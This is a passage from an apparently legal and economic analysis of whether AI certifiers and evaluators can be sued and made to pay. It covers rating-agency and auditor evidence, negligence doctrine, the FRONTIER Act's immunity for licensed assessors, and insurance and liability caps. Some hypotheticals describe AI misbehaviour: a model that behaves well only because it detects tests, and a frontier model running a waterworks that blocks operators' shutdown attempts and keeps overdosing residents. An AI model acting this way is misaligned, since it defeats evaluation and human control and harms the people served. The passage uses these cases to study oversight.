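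The financial crisis may explain part of this, because investors probably reacted more strongly to bad news in 2008 than in 2011. It is a weaker explanation for why the effects were concentrated in industries where Fitch had a small market share. In those industries, the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold. Earlier research had found that Moody's and S&P guarded their reputations more carefully where they faced less competition from Fitch.

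Dimitrov and colleagues could measure the harm from this caution but not its main benefit. None of the bonds in their sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, before or after the Act, so they could not test whether the agencies had become better at spotting companies about to fail. They also left out mortgage securities, whose ratings had caused most of the damage in the crisis, because that market had changed too much for a fair comparison. Dodd-Frank both strengthened the SEC's powers and made private lawsuits easier to bring, so the results cannot show which of the two the agencies feared.

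Lower ratings can also harm the companies that receive them. Arthur and Rabarison (2021) report in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after the Act than similar companies without ratings. Arthur and Rabarison attribute this to the companies' fear of a further downgrade, which would have been costly.

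A certifier could protect itself in the same way. In the water case, the certifier would be safest recommending that every waterworks keep its human operators, whatever the tests showed, because nobody poisoned by a dosing system could then blame the certifier. But developers would have little reason to make their systems safer if they could not earn a better verdict, and the recommendations would not help a waterworks tell which systems were dangerous.

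Some excessive caution may still be worthwhile when a mistake could poison a town. Without the sensor tests, the chance of a $500 million accident was 2%, so approving the system carried an expected harm of $10 million. If human operators would have prevented the accident and cost less than that, refusing approval would have benefited the town, even if the certifier refused only to protect itself. The sensor tests would be better value, because they cost $2 million and could show which systems need the operators.

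### Rechecks without lawsuits

The strongest evidence that incentives can make auditors more accurate comes from the pollution experiment in Gujarat, where changes to how auditors were chosen, paid and checked cut false reports of compliance by 80% without any lawsuits. The researchers could compare each auditor's figures with an independent measurement, because other engineers measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. None of the studies of liability had such a direct check on auditors' accuracy.

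The old fees were too low to cover an honest audit. Plants outside the scheme paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. The researchers paid a flat 45,000 in the first year. In the second year, they paid 52,500 to the half of auditors whose readings were closest to the rechecks and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

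Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the scheme depended on the others. Higher pay would have achieved little without rechecks, because a plant could still have bribed its auditor. Rechecks alone would have been weak if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients. Even an auditor the plant could not dismiss would have cut corners if the fee did not cover the cost of taking the readings.

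The threat of a lawsuit changes much less than the Gujarat reforms did. The client still chooses the auditor and sets the fee, and the only new incentive is the possibility, sometimes remote, of a claim after something has gone wrong. The Gujarat auditors knew that engineers would recheck one reading in five, whether or not anyone had been harmed. In the United States, only about one severe restatement in fifty was followed within a year by a federal class action against the auditor.

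The plants also had to believe that the regulator would act on honest reports. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, which fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The experiment lasted only two years, and it concerned pollution, which a second engineer could easily measure again. A regulator could similarly check an AI certifier's work by paying another laboratory to repeat a fifth of its tests. This would expose a certifier that had invented its results, but not necessarily one that had never agreed to test faulty sensors, unless the second laboratory was free to add its own tests.

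### Why the evidence does not reach rare disasters

These researchers all studied things that happen often enough to count, such as bankruptcies, restatements and pollution readings. Catastrophes caused by certified AI systems would hopefully be far rarer. Suppose stronger liability made certifiers test more carefully, which cut the chance that a certified system would poison a town from one in 5,000 certificates to one in 10,000. If certifiers issued 10,000 certificates under each rule, there would be an average of two poisonings under the weaker rule and one under the stronger. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

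Researchers could count tests instead of disasters, but certifiers might respond to liability by doing more of the work that courts already expect. In the water case, the certifier could double its tests under ordinary conditions and still miss what happens when a sensor fails. The test count would then rise without making a catastrophe less likely.

The existing studies also provide little evidence about how a firm behaves when a single claim could exceed everything it owns. Ernst & Young paid $335 million over Cendant and continued auditing. The partners in the British study had less personal wealth at stake after their firms switched, but all of the firms' business capital was still at risk.

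Auditors can also learn from each other's lawsuits. Shareholders named an average of 26 auditors a year in the class actions that Honigsberg and colleagues studied, so an audit firm's lawyers can tell its partners which shortcuts tend to get firms sued. If no certified dosing system has ever poisoned anyone, certifiers have no such cases to study, and no court will decide what careful testing should have included until after the first accident.

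## Could victims sue an AI certifier under present and proposed law?

The first people injured by a wrongly certified AI system will have no earlier case like theirs to rely on. In the United States, they would have to sue under ordinary negligence law, which varies by state. The residents in the water case would have a fair chance of winning. People harmed by a general-purpose AI model would often have a weaker claim against its assessor. A bill before Congress would also bar most claims against licensed assessors after the worst disasters.

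### The residents' claim

The residents have good arguments, based on *Hempstead* (the fire extinguisher case) and *Hanberry* (the shoe case), that the certifier owed them a duty of care, because it knew the dosing system would treat drinking water. The closed businesses lost only money, so their claims would almost certainly fail.

A duty is less certain if the certifier examined a general-purpose model that thousands of companies build into their own products. The certifier cannot know whether the model will run a waterworks, a pharmacy or a video game, or who might get hurt. The number of possible victims could count against a duty, as it did in the case about arsenic in Bangladesh. But a certifier that agrees to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon knows what the danger is and that it threatens the public at large. A court could treat that as a reason to impose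 a duty or as a reason to fear unlimited liability.

To prove breach, the residents would have to show what a careful certifier would have done. AI certifiers have few settled practices, and these are changing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service that combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. If other certifiers adopt this practice, a court might find a certifier careless for testing only once.

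Courts can set a standard of care before a trade agrees on one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although hardly any tug company supplied them. The residents could also point out that sensors have always failed in industrial plants, and that engineers routinely test how control systems respond to such failures. Victims of a less familiar failure would find breach harder to prove. If a model behaved well only because it detected the tests, they would need an expert to explain how a competent certifier would have discovered this, and other experts might disagree.

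The residents have a stronger case on causation, because the waterworks would have kept its human operators if the certifier had refused the certificate. Assessors of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, rarely have that much influence, because the developer can release the model whatever the assessor writes. Victims would then have to prove that a careful report would have changed the developer's mind or led a government to intervene. The wine company recovered some damages for a 10% chance that its shareholders would have acted. But people suing over physical injuries generally have to show that careful work would more likely than not have prevented the injury, so they would usually recover nothing for a 10% chance.

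Causation also becomes harder to prove if the developer has updated the system since the tests. The certifier could argue, as Underwriters Laboratories did, that the product that caused the harm was not the one it had approved. The residents would have to show that the fault was already in the tested version, which may be impossible if nobody kept a copy of it. A court might be less sympathetic to a certifier that had promised continuous monitoring, or that knew updates were coming and put neither a version number nor an expiry date on its certificate.

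The certifier's last defence, that the certificate was only an opinion, would probably fail as it did in *Hanberry*. An assessor that publishes its findings to everyone has a better argument. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which to eat and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, partly to protect free expression. But the publisher had not written the book or claimed to have verified it, whereas an AI assessor runs the tests itself and presents the results as its own.

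### Reports that stop short of a certificate

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and similar evaluators publish reports that are more limited than certificates. These reports address particular questions, describe the evidence and its weaknesses, and may leave out material the developer considers confidential.

These differences would help an evaluator in court. If the evaluator had agreed only to answer a narrow question, victims would find it harder to show that it had taken responsibility for their safety. Bureau Veritas won on this kind of argument in the Rana Plaza case. If the report described the evaluator's doubts, a company that ignored them could hardly claim to have relied on the report reasonably. And if no customer's or regulator's decision depended on the report, a careless report might not have caused any harm.

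Desai warns that customers might mistake a report's limited findings for a broader endorsement if major risks fall outside the evaluator's scope. An evaluator can reduce this danger, and its own legal exposure, by stating plainly what it did not test. That exposure would grow if insurers or large customers began to demand a favourable report before dealing with a developer, because the report would then serve as a certificate.

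Redactions increase the evaluator's legal risk. When a favourable conclusion rests on evidence that the public cannot see, readers have to rely on the evaluator's superior knowledge. In the CalPERS case, such reliance was a reason to treat a rating as a statement of fact. A redaction might also remove a caveat that would have made readers cautious. The evaluator could reasonably blame the developer for that only if the evaluator had objected or had warned readers that something important was missing.

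### What the law provides now

Courts have not yet settled when a developer is liable for what its AI system does, let alone when a certifier is. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a class action in California over a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The claimants argue that OpenAI cannot escape liability by arguing that its system acted autonomously. Duball also reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" before selling its shares to the public.

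Six companies have promised to hire outside assessors, but this promise gives victims no new rights. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee the results (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirements. Its text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

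In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Desai adds that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. She runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but she is right that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The accord would therefore give little help to a victim trying to prove breach. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. If courts later treat those standards as evidence of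 what careful assessors do, the developers will have helped set the standards by which their own assessors are judged.

California has gone further by passing a law on independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. Early versions of the bill, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, the courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. In the water case, a careless certificate would have made the developer harder to sue, leaving the residents more dependent on a claim against the certifier.

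The law that California enacted in September 2026 is much more modest. The official summary of its final version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), mentions neither this presumption nor any immunity for IVOs. The law gives a state agency until January 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of IVOs, with advice from working groups. Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028, but as *Caparo* showed, making audits compulsory does not by itself let outsiders sue a careless auditor.

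In the EU, the AI Act of 2024 requires notified bodies to assess some high-risk AI systems before developers can sell them, although most of its rules on such systems do not yet apply. Article 31(9) requires a notified body to carry appropriate liability insurance, unless its member state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. But the Act gives victims no right to compensation from a notified body, so the insurance helps them only if national law makes the body liable. The breast implant litigation showed how uncertain that can be.

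A European town might have no notified body to sue. The Act treats safety components in the water supply as high-risk but lets developers assess these systems themselves. If a developer bought a private certificate to reassure its customers, the certifier would be an ordinary company, which Article 31(9) does not require to carry insurance.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not fill this gap, because it does not list notified bodies among the parties that can be liable. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defects whether or not they were careless. Importers, and sometimes distributors and online platforms, can also be liable. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims based on carelessness easier to prove by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems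 and sometimes letting courts presume causation. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Even under those rules, the residents would have needed some other law to establish that the certifier owed them a duty.

### The FRONTIER Act's immunity

Only one of these American measures, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), deals directly with whether victims could sue an assessor, and it is not yet law. It is a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with co-sponsors from both parties. The House sent it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further progress as of September. Its prospects are doubtful. Duball reported at the end of September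 that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse.

The bill would apply its strictest rules to developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. Each would have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the IVO would report to the department and the developer on whether the developer's safety policies and practices were adequate. The bill treats them as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of causing a catastrophe.

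Section 5(q) begins by making an IVO immune from all claims, under federal or state law, for losses that result from or relate to "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it assessed. The only condition is that the IVO held a licence at the time of the assessment. It keeps the immunity even if its work was careless, and apparently even if it later loses the licence. Because the clause covers every kind of claim, it would stop injured people, investors and even the developer from suing the IVO.

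The definition of catastrophic risk limits this protection by the size of the harm and by what the model does. The risk must be that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon in a way that is not publicly available; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

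The poisoning in the water case would not qualify, however many people it put in hospital. The dosing system was responding to false readings from a failed sensor, and it never attacked anyone or escaped its operators' control. Suppose instead that a frontier model from one of the largest developers runs the waterworks. It blocks the operators' attempts to shut it down and keeps overdosing the supply, and 300 residents fall seriously ill. A licensed IVO had assessed the model and carelessly skipped a test that would have revealed this behaviour. In that case, the immunity would bar the residents' negligence claim against the IVO.

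The residents might argue that the IVO never "assessed" the model, only the developer's policies and practices, but this argument looks weak because other parts of the bill refer to models that an IVO has assessed or verified. The definition also covers only "foreseeable" risks, which would exclude a disaster that nobody could have predicted. That would not help them much, because a negligence claim over such a disaster would probably fail anyway.

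Section 5(q) makes a single exception, for death or serious physical injury that an IVO causes through wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the PREP Act, a 2005 law that protects those who make or administer vaccines and other treatments in a public health emergency. Under that definition, a claimant must prove that the defendant acted "intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose", knew that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm would very probably outweigh the benefit (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The PREP Act also requires courts to treat this standard as stricter than recklessness, which is often enough to make an auditor liable for securities fraud.

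An IVO could behave very badly and still fall outside this definition. Suppose it ran the missing test, found that the model would resist being shut down, put the chance of a disaster at one in two, and signed a favourable report to keep its client. Its purpose seems wrongful, and it knew the report was unjustified, but its lawyers could argue that an even chance of disaster does not make harm "highly probable". In the water case, ordinary negligence liability gave the certifier an expected loss of $25 million for approving a system this dangerous, whereas with the immunity the IVO would expect to lose almost nothing in court.

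Under the rest of section 5(q), only an injured person, or someone representing them, could sue under the exception, so the owner of a burned-down factory would have no claim against an IVO even for wilful misconduct. The claimant would need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual civil test of more likely than not. An IVO that had met all its obligations and followed the government's rules and recommendations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. This would not protect an IVO that lied, because the bill also forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations.

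Only a federal court could hear the case. Unless federal law overrode it, the court would apply the law of the state where the misconduct happened, which may be far from the town where people fell ill. The claimants could not demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request. Investors suing auditors for securities fraud face a similar obstacle. Here the claimants would at least have the redacted copy of the IVO's report that the developer would have to publish, but the best evidence of what the IVO knew would probably be in its own emails.

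Another difference from the PREP Act, which matters more to the injured, is that the FRONTIER Act contains no compensation fund. The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* explains that people who die or suffer serious injuries from a treatment protected by the PREP Act may be eligible for compensation even though they cannot sue. Under the FRONTIER Act, the residents would have to recover their losses from the developer, which gets no such immunity.

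### Who could still be sued

Victims of smaller disasters could still sue an IVO under ordinary law. If the runaway model had made 40 people seriously ill and caused $200 million in property damage, the harm would have fallen below both thresholds. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk has materialised only when harm on that scale has occurred, although the IVO might object that the risk it had overlooked was catastrophic and the town was lucky the harm was not worse. On the more natural reading, a careless IVO could be sued by as many as 50 injured people, but not if more were injured.

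The bill would also create a second kind of assessor, which would get no immunity. Under section 4(c), developers that have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had complied with their own published safety policies. The auditor's fee could not depend on the result, and neither firm could have a financial interest in the other. The largest developers would need both this auditor and an IVO.

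| What happened after the model escaped control | Claim against the licensed IVO | Claim against the compliance auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 300 people fell seriously ill, and the assessor had been careless | Barred | Ordinary negligence claim |
| 40 people fell seriously ill, with $200 million in property damage, and the assessor had been careless | Ordinary negligence claim | Ordinary negligence claim |
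| 300 people fell seriously ill, and the assessor had knowingly signed a false report | Only for wilful misconduct, under the federal exception | Negligence or fraud claim under state law |
| Businesses closed after 300 people fell ill, and the assessor had knowingly signed a false report | Barred | Fraud claim, if they had relied on the report |

A claim against the compliance auditor would often fail even without an immunity. A developer that followed a poor safety policy would pass this audit, and the auditor would have done its job. The IVO is responsible for judging whether the policy was good enough, and the victims could not sue the IVO. They would have a better claim against the auditor if it carelessly failed to notice that the developer had ignored a sound policy.

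The position is less clear when one firm serves as both IVO and compliance auditor for the same developer. Section 5(q) protects any licensed IVO against all claims arising from a catastrophe with a model it assessed, and does not say that the claim must concern its work as an IVO. The firm could therefore argue that the immunity also covers its compliance audits. Subcontractors could argue that they are immune too, because the bill provides that a subcontractor "shall stand in the place of" the IVO that hired it. But the bill then lists obligations rather than protections, and section 5(q) mentions only licensed IVOs.

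State law would still matter for anyone the immunity does not cover. Section 9 would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits, so it could displace the Illinois requirement. But it would preserve generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, such as negligence law. An IVO with a Californian designation but no federal licence would have no federal immunity.

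### Is the immunity justified?

Supporters of independent verification want there to be enough assessors. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes it, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework for such verification yet. Under the Act, the largest developers' duty to hire an IVO would begin only a year after the government had licensed one with the capacity to take on the work. If fear of ruinous claims kept every firm from applying for a licence, that duty would never take effect. The bill also requires an annual report to Congress on how many assessors there are and what keeps others out, so its drafters were evidently aware that assessors might be scarce.

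This worry has a precedent, since the rating agencies refused to act as experts in 2010. A new firm with a few dozen staff would have even more reason to refuse work that could lead to a claim for billions. Insurers may not help much, because they have no past disasters from which to estimate the cost. Lord Steyn had a similar concern about the cost of insurance for classification societies, but Lord Lloyd pointed out that nobody had shown what it would be.

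Immunity could also make assessors' reports more candid and useful. An IVO would have to put every weakness it found in writing, and each one could later help a claimant prove that it had known about the danger and underestimated it, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to write vaguely. But hiding a known weakness would look even worse in court, so a liable IVO might equally decide to report every conceivable problem, much as the rating agencies seem to have become more defensive after 2010. The government would then struggle to tell serious warnings from defensive ones.

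The main objection to the immunity is that it removes the threat of liability where carelessness can do the most damage. An immune IVO would save nothing in damages by running even a cheap test that halved the chance of a catastrophe. Justice Kennard's reply to fears of excessive liability in the Osborne case, that plaintiffs must still prove breach and causation, applies here too. That requirement would protect assessors considerably in a case about a frontier model, where victims might struggle to prove either.

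Some critics of the White House accord want more liability. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who told NPR that reducing AI's risks requires "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the competition between developers. He was talking about developers rather than their assessors, so a defender of the immunity could accept his argument and still favor protecting IVOs. Developers would remain liable and would have far more money than IVOs.

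That reply is persuasive about compensation, because a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue can pay much more than a small assessor could. The victims of a catastrophe would therefore lose little if they could not also sue the IVO. The reply is less persuasive about deterrence, since the developer chooses and pays the IVO and may prefer one that does not examine its work too closely. Outside the courts, the main pressure on the IVO would come from its reputation and the risk of losing its licence.

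The immunity is also broader than the arguments for it justify. New assessors might reasonably refuse to risk bankruptcy over an honest mistake, but that is no reason to protect reckless assessors, or large established firms that could afford insurance. The bill gives compliance auditors no immunity, yet it relies on firms being willing to audit the same developers every year. These auditors would face much the same shortage of experience and insurance as IVOs, and victims who could not sue the IVO would have more reason to sue them.

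## Could a certifier pay for a catastrophe?

Even without legal immunity, a certifier can pay only what it has and what its insurers cover. In the water case, a court might order the certifier to pay $500 million over a system it charged $4 million to assess. If it had $50 million and no insurance, the victims would collect a tenth of the award and the certifier would close. A disaster caused by a frontier model could do hundreds of times as much harm.

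### Harm beyond what a certifier owns

A party that cannot pay a damages award in full is called judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how this affects the care people take. Someone who owns $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, just as if the harm had been $30,000. The victims bear the other $70,000, so the prospect of that loss gives the person no reason to be careful.

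The earlier condition for taking a precaution therefore needs a correction. If the certifier has assets of A, it takes the precaution only if

**c < (p₀ − p₁) × q × min(D, A)**

where min(D, A) is the smaller of the damages and the assets. As before, c is the cost of the precaution, p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of harm without it and with it, and q is the chance that a court makes the certifier pay.

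Suppose a round of tests would cut the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. The tests would be worth 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million, to society. They would be worth only 0.001 × $50 million, or $50,000, to a certifier with $50 million in assets, even if a court would certainly make it pay, so the certifier would not spend $60,000 on them. Raising the damages to $1 trillion would not change its decision, because it would still lose only $50 million.

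This calculation assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule applied without error, testing would again remove all of the certifier's expected liability, which here is 0.002 × $50 million, or $100,000. That is still only a thousandth of what the tests are worth.

The choice between strict liability and negligence matters more when the harm is closer to the value of the certifier's assets. In Shavell's model, a party can increase care gradually, and each extra dollar spent on it reduces the risk by less than the last. The best level of care, x, minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)D. Under strict liability, a party whose assets, A, are less than the harm, D, minimises x + p(x)A instead, if it cares only about its average outcome. It takes no care if A is small enough, and more as A grows. Under negligence, it also takes too little care when A is small. But Shavell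 proves that above some level of A, still below D, meeting the legal standard in full costs the party less than risking all its assets. A party can therefore have enough reason to take proper care without being able to pay for the harm. The proof assumes that courts know what proper care is, which would be a generous assumption about AI testing.

Limited assets also encourage people to do things they should not do at all. Shavell's example is an electricity company that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because the company has only $100 million to lose. A certifier could approve a system for the same reason. Suppose the best available tests leave a 1% chance that the system will cause $100 billion of harm, and the certifier has $50 million in assets and earns a $4 million fee. The expected harm is $1 billion, but under strict liability the certifier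 expects to lose only $500,000, which is less than its fee. A negligence rule would discourage the approval only if courts could treat the decision to approve as careless even when the testing was not.

### What certifiers could pay

Specialist evaluators of AI models can be very small. METR had revenue of $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc* lists net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months of spending at that rate. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new hiring supported by donors, so METR has probably grown since then, but a larger payroll does not necessarily leave more for claimants. Although METR does not issue certificates, a certifier with the same net assets could pay only about 1% of the award in the water case.

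The largest audit firms have far higher incomes, but they own little they could sell to pay a claim. Once their insurance runs out, the money has to come mainly from the future earnings of their partners, who can leave the firm. In a study for the European Commission, the consultancy London Economics and Ralf Ewert, a professor at Goethe University in Frankfurt, estimated how large a claim each of the four biggest British firms could survive (Ewert, 2006, *Study on the Economic Impact of Auditors’ Liability Regimes*).

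Representatives of the Big Four networks, to which these firms belong, had said that partners would tolerate losing 15% to 20% of their income for three or four years. Beyond that, they said, partners would leave in large numbers and the firm would collapse. The study also assumed that profits would fall by 10% as clients left. On these assumptions, a 15% cut over three years would raise between €170 million and €365 million, depending on the firm, and a 20% cut over four years would raise between €255 million and €540 million (about $690 million at the study's exchange rate). A firm that paid this much could not survive a second claim of that size soon after.

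The networks stood to gain from a limit on their liability, so they had a reason to understate how much lost income their partners would tolerate. The study supports the networks' claim with the example of Laventhol & Horwath. After several large awards against it, the firm halved its partners' drawings in April 1990. Many partners left. The firm cut drawings by a further 80% in October and filed for bankruptcy in November. This shows how quickly an audit firm can collapse, but the partners who left after losing half their income might have stayed if they had lost only a fifth.

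The estimates are also twenty years old, and a large firm could presumably pay more today. But even ten times the highest estimate would cover only about 7% of a $100 billion catastrophe.

The worldwide revenue of a Big Four network is a poor guide to what victims could collect, because each network consists of separate national firms. At the time of the study, no court had held a network liable for an audit by one of its members, although two American cases had raised the question. The other members might rescue a firm whose failure would damage them all, but they would have little reason to contribute if the claim were so large that the firm would fail anyway.

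A large testing company could be easier to collect from if it kept its profits and owned valuable laboratories. The table includes a hypothetical company of this kind that could pay $2 billion. The table leaves out insurance. It starts at $1 billion of harm because the FRONTIER Act uses that amount of property damage as one of its thresholds for a catastrophe.

| Certifier | Most it could pay | Share of a $1 billion harm | Share of a $100 billion harm | Share of a $1 trillion harm |
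|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist with METR's net assets | $5.4 million | 0.5% | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| The certifier in the example above | $50 million | 5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| The largest British audit firm, on the highest 2006 estimate | $690 million | 69% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| A hypothetical testing company | $2 billion | 100% | 2% | 0.2% |

Under strict liability, each of these percentages is also the share of a precaution's value that the certifier would take into account. A certifier with $50 million would pay for a precaution against a $100 billion harm only if the precaution was worth more than 2,000 times its cost. The testing company would pay only if the precaution was worth more than 50 times its cost.

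### What insurers would add

Insurance can pay victims far more than the certifier owns, but a certifier with few assets has little reason to buy it. Suppose the certifier with $50 million faces a 1% chance of owing $500 million. Full cover would cost at least $5 million, the insurer's expected payout. Without insurance, the certifier's expected loss is only $500,000, so the other $4.5 million of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

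A certifier that cared only about its average profit would therefore buy no insurance. A more cautious certifier might buy some to avoid ruin, but in Shavell's model even a cautious party buys none if its assets are below a certain level.

Audit firms wanted insurance, but insurers lost heavily selling it to them. Between 1981 and 1992, claims cost insurers $3.05 for every dollar of premium in the United States and $2.66 elsewhere, according to Ewert. By 2006, the insurance on sale would have covered less than 5% of some of the largest claims against European firms. The big networks had set up their own insurance companies, known as captives. These bought some protection from outside insurers, but its price had doubled in five years and it covered less than before. Since a captive's money comes largely from the network it insures, it can spread a loss among the member firms but adds little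 outside money.

The amounts claimed exaggerate the danger. In October 2005, large European audit firms faced 28 actual or potential claims of more than €79 million each, including five of more than €785 million. Yet all the claims against these firms had cost an average of only €147 million a year between 1981 and 2003, and about €470 million in the worst year. Claimants often accept much less than they ask for, as NMC's administrators did when they settled with EY for about 5% of their claim. But an insurer that covers the largest claims must be able to pay if one succeeds in full.

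According to the study, insurance was scarce partly because insurers found it hard to predict when a large claim would arise and how much it would cost. They also had too few audit firms to spread the risk across. Both problems would affect AI certifiers, which are few and have no history of catastrophic claims.

Software creates a further problem because one fault can cause many losses. A motor insurer can rely on most of its customers not crashing on the same day. But if hundreds of waterworks ran the same certified system, one overlooked fault could poison many towns within a week. An insurer could protect itself by capping its total payout for claims arising from one certificate. The certifier would then have cover for an ordinary accident but not for most of the cost of a catastrophe.

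Insurance can also make a certifier less careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it, since they can charge careless customers more. When insurers cannot observe care, the customer has less to lose from an accident and gets no discount for being careful. In Shavell's earlier model, a fully insured party takes no care if its insurer cannot observe it.

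An insurer could easily check whether an AI certifier had run the tests it promised, but would find it much harder to judge whether the certifier had chosen the right ones. The mistake in the water case was the choice of tests. An insurer could hire experts to review that choice, but it would have to find people who knew more about the system's dangers than the certifier did.

Lawmakers could instead require certifiers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell objects that this can exclude firms that should be allowed to operate. He imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm, but accidents are so unlikely that the expected harm is only $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who were willing to pay that $100,000 and might have been reasonably careful. A high minimum for AI certifiers would favour established audit firms over small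 newcomers. Langenbucher notes that these newcomers often concentrate on specific technical questions, so the rule could exclude some of the firms best able to find faults.

The House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act sets no minimum level of assets or insurance for IVOs. It would let the Commerce Department add any rules reasonably necessary for licensing them, so the department might set a minimum. But the bill would also make IVOs immune from most claims over a catastrophe, so the required assets or insurance would have few claims to cover.

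### Legal limits on what auditors pay

European policymakers responded to the shortage of insurance by trying to reduce what auditors could owe. In June 2008 the EU's internal market commissioner, Charlie McCreevy, said that unlimited liability with insufficient insurance was "no longer tenable", according to Insurance Journal's *EU Seeks to Limit Auditor Liability to Boost Sector, Attract Insurance* (2008). He argued that this combination kept new firms out of the international audit market and threatened the existing ones.

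The European Commission's *limitation of the civil liability of statutory auditors and audit firms* (2008) advised member states to limit auditors' liability for audits of listed companies, except where the auditor had intentionally breached its duties. It suggested three methods. A state could set a maximum amount or a formula for calculating one. It could adopt proportionate liability, as the United States had done in 1995 for reckless auditors. Or it could let a company and its auditor agree on a limit, provided that shareholders approved the limit, the company published it in its accounts and a court could review it.

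The Commission intended the limit to apply to claims by outsiders as well as by the company, but also said that it should not prevent injured parties from being "fairly compensated". These aims conflict if the auditor is the only defendant with money, because under proportionate liability victims would then recover only the auditor's share of their losses. The Commission left member states to resolve the conflict.

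Germany raised its fixed caps on auditors' liability in 2021, after the Wirecard scandal. The cap for listed companies rose to €16 million and stopped applying to gross negligence. Baker McKenzie's *The impact of the FISG for auditors in Germany* (2021) lists new caps of €4 million for unlisted banks and insurers and €1.5 million for other companies, both up from €1 million. The law firm doubted that the reform would prevent another scandal, and warned that insurers might refuse to cover the higher risk or charge much more for it. Austria's limits for negligent audits include €2 million for small and medium-sized companies and €4 million for large ones, according to Jusline, an online collection of Austrian law.

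A liability cap affects an auditor's incentives the same way a lack of money does. If the cap is lower than both the damages and the firm's assets, it replaces them in the formula. In the water case, with a cap of $16 million, the sensor tests would save the certifier at most $160,000 under strict liability and $320,000 under negligence. Since the tests cost $2 million, even a certifier worth billions would skip them if liability was its only concern. Removing the cap for gross negligence would restore the incentive only if a court was likely to find that skipping the tests was grossly negligent.

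A cap set above the certifier's assets changes little, because victims could not have collected the difference. Because firms' assets differ, it is hard to choose one cap for a whole profession. Ewert concludes that a fairly high cap might keep the Big Four careful but would not persuade many medium-sized firms to compete with them. A cap low enough to attract those firms might give the Big Four too little reason to be careful. The gap between an AI specialist with $5 million and a Big Four firm is even wider. A formula based on the certifier's size would therefore make more sense than a fixed amount.

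It is also unclear how much a cap would help attract new firms. Medium-sized audit firms surveyed by London Economics did not describe unlimited liability and scarce insurance as a major obstacle to auditing large companies, though some called the problem very important in later discussions. London Economics suggests, plausibly, that the survey answers reflected the smaller clients these firms already had. But firms discussing a possible limit on their own liability also had a reason to stress the problem.

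### Deterrence without full payment

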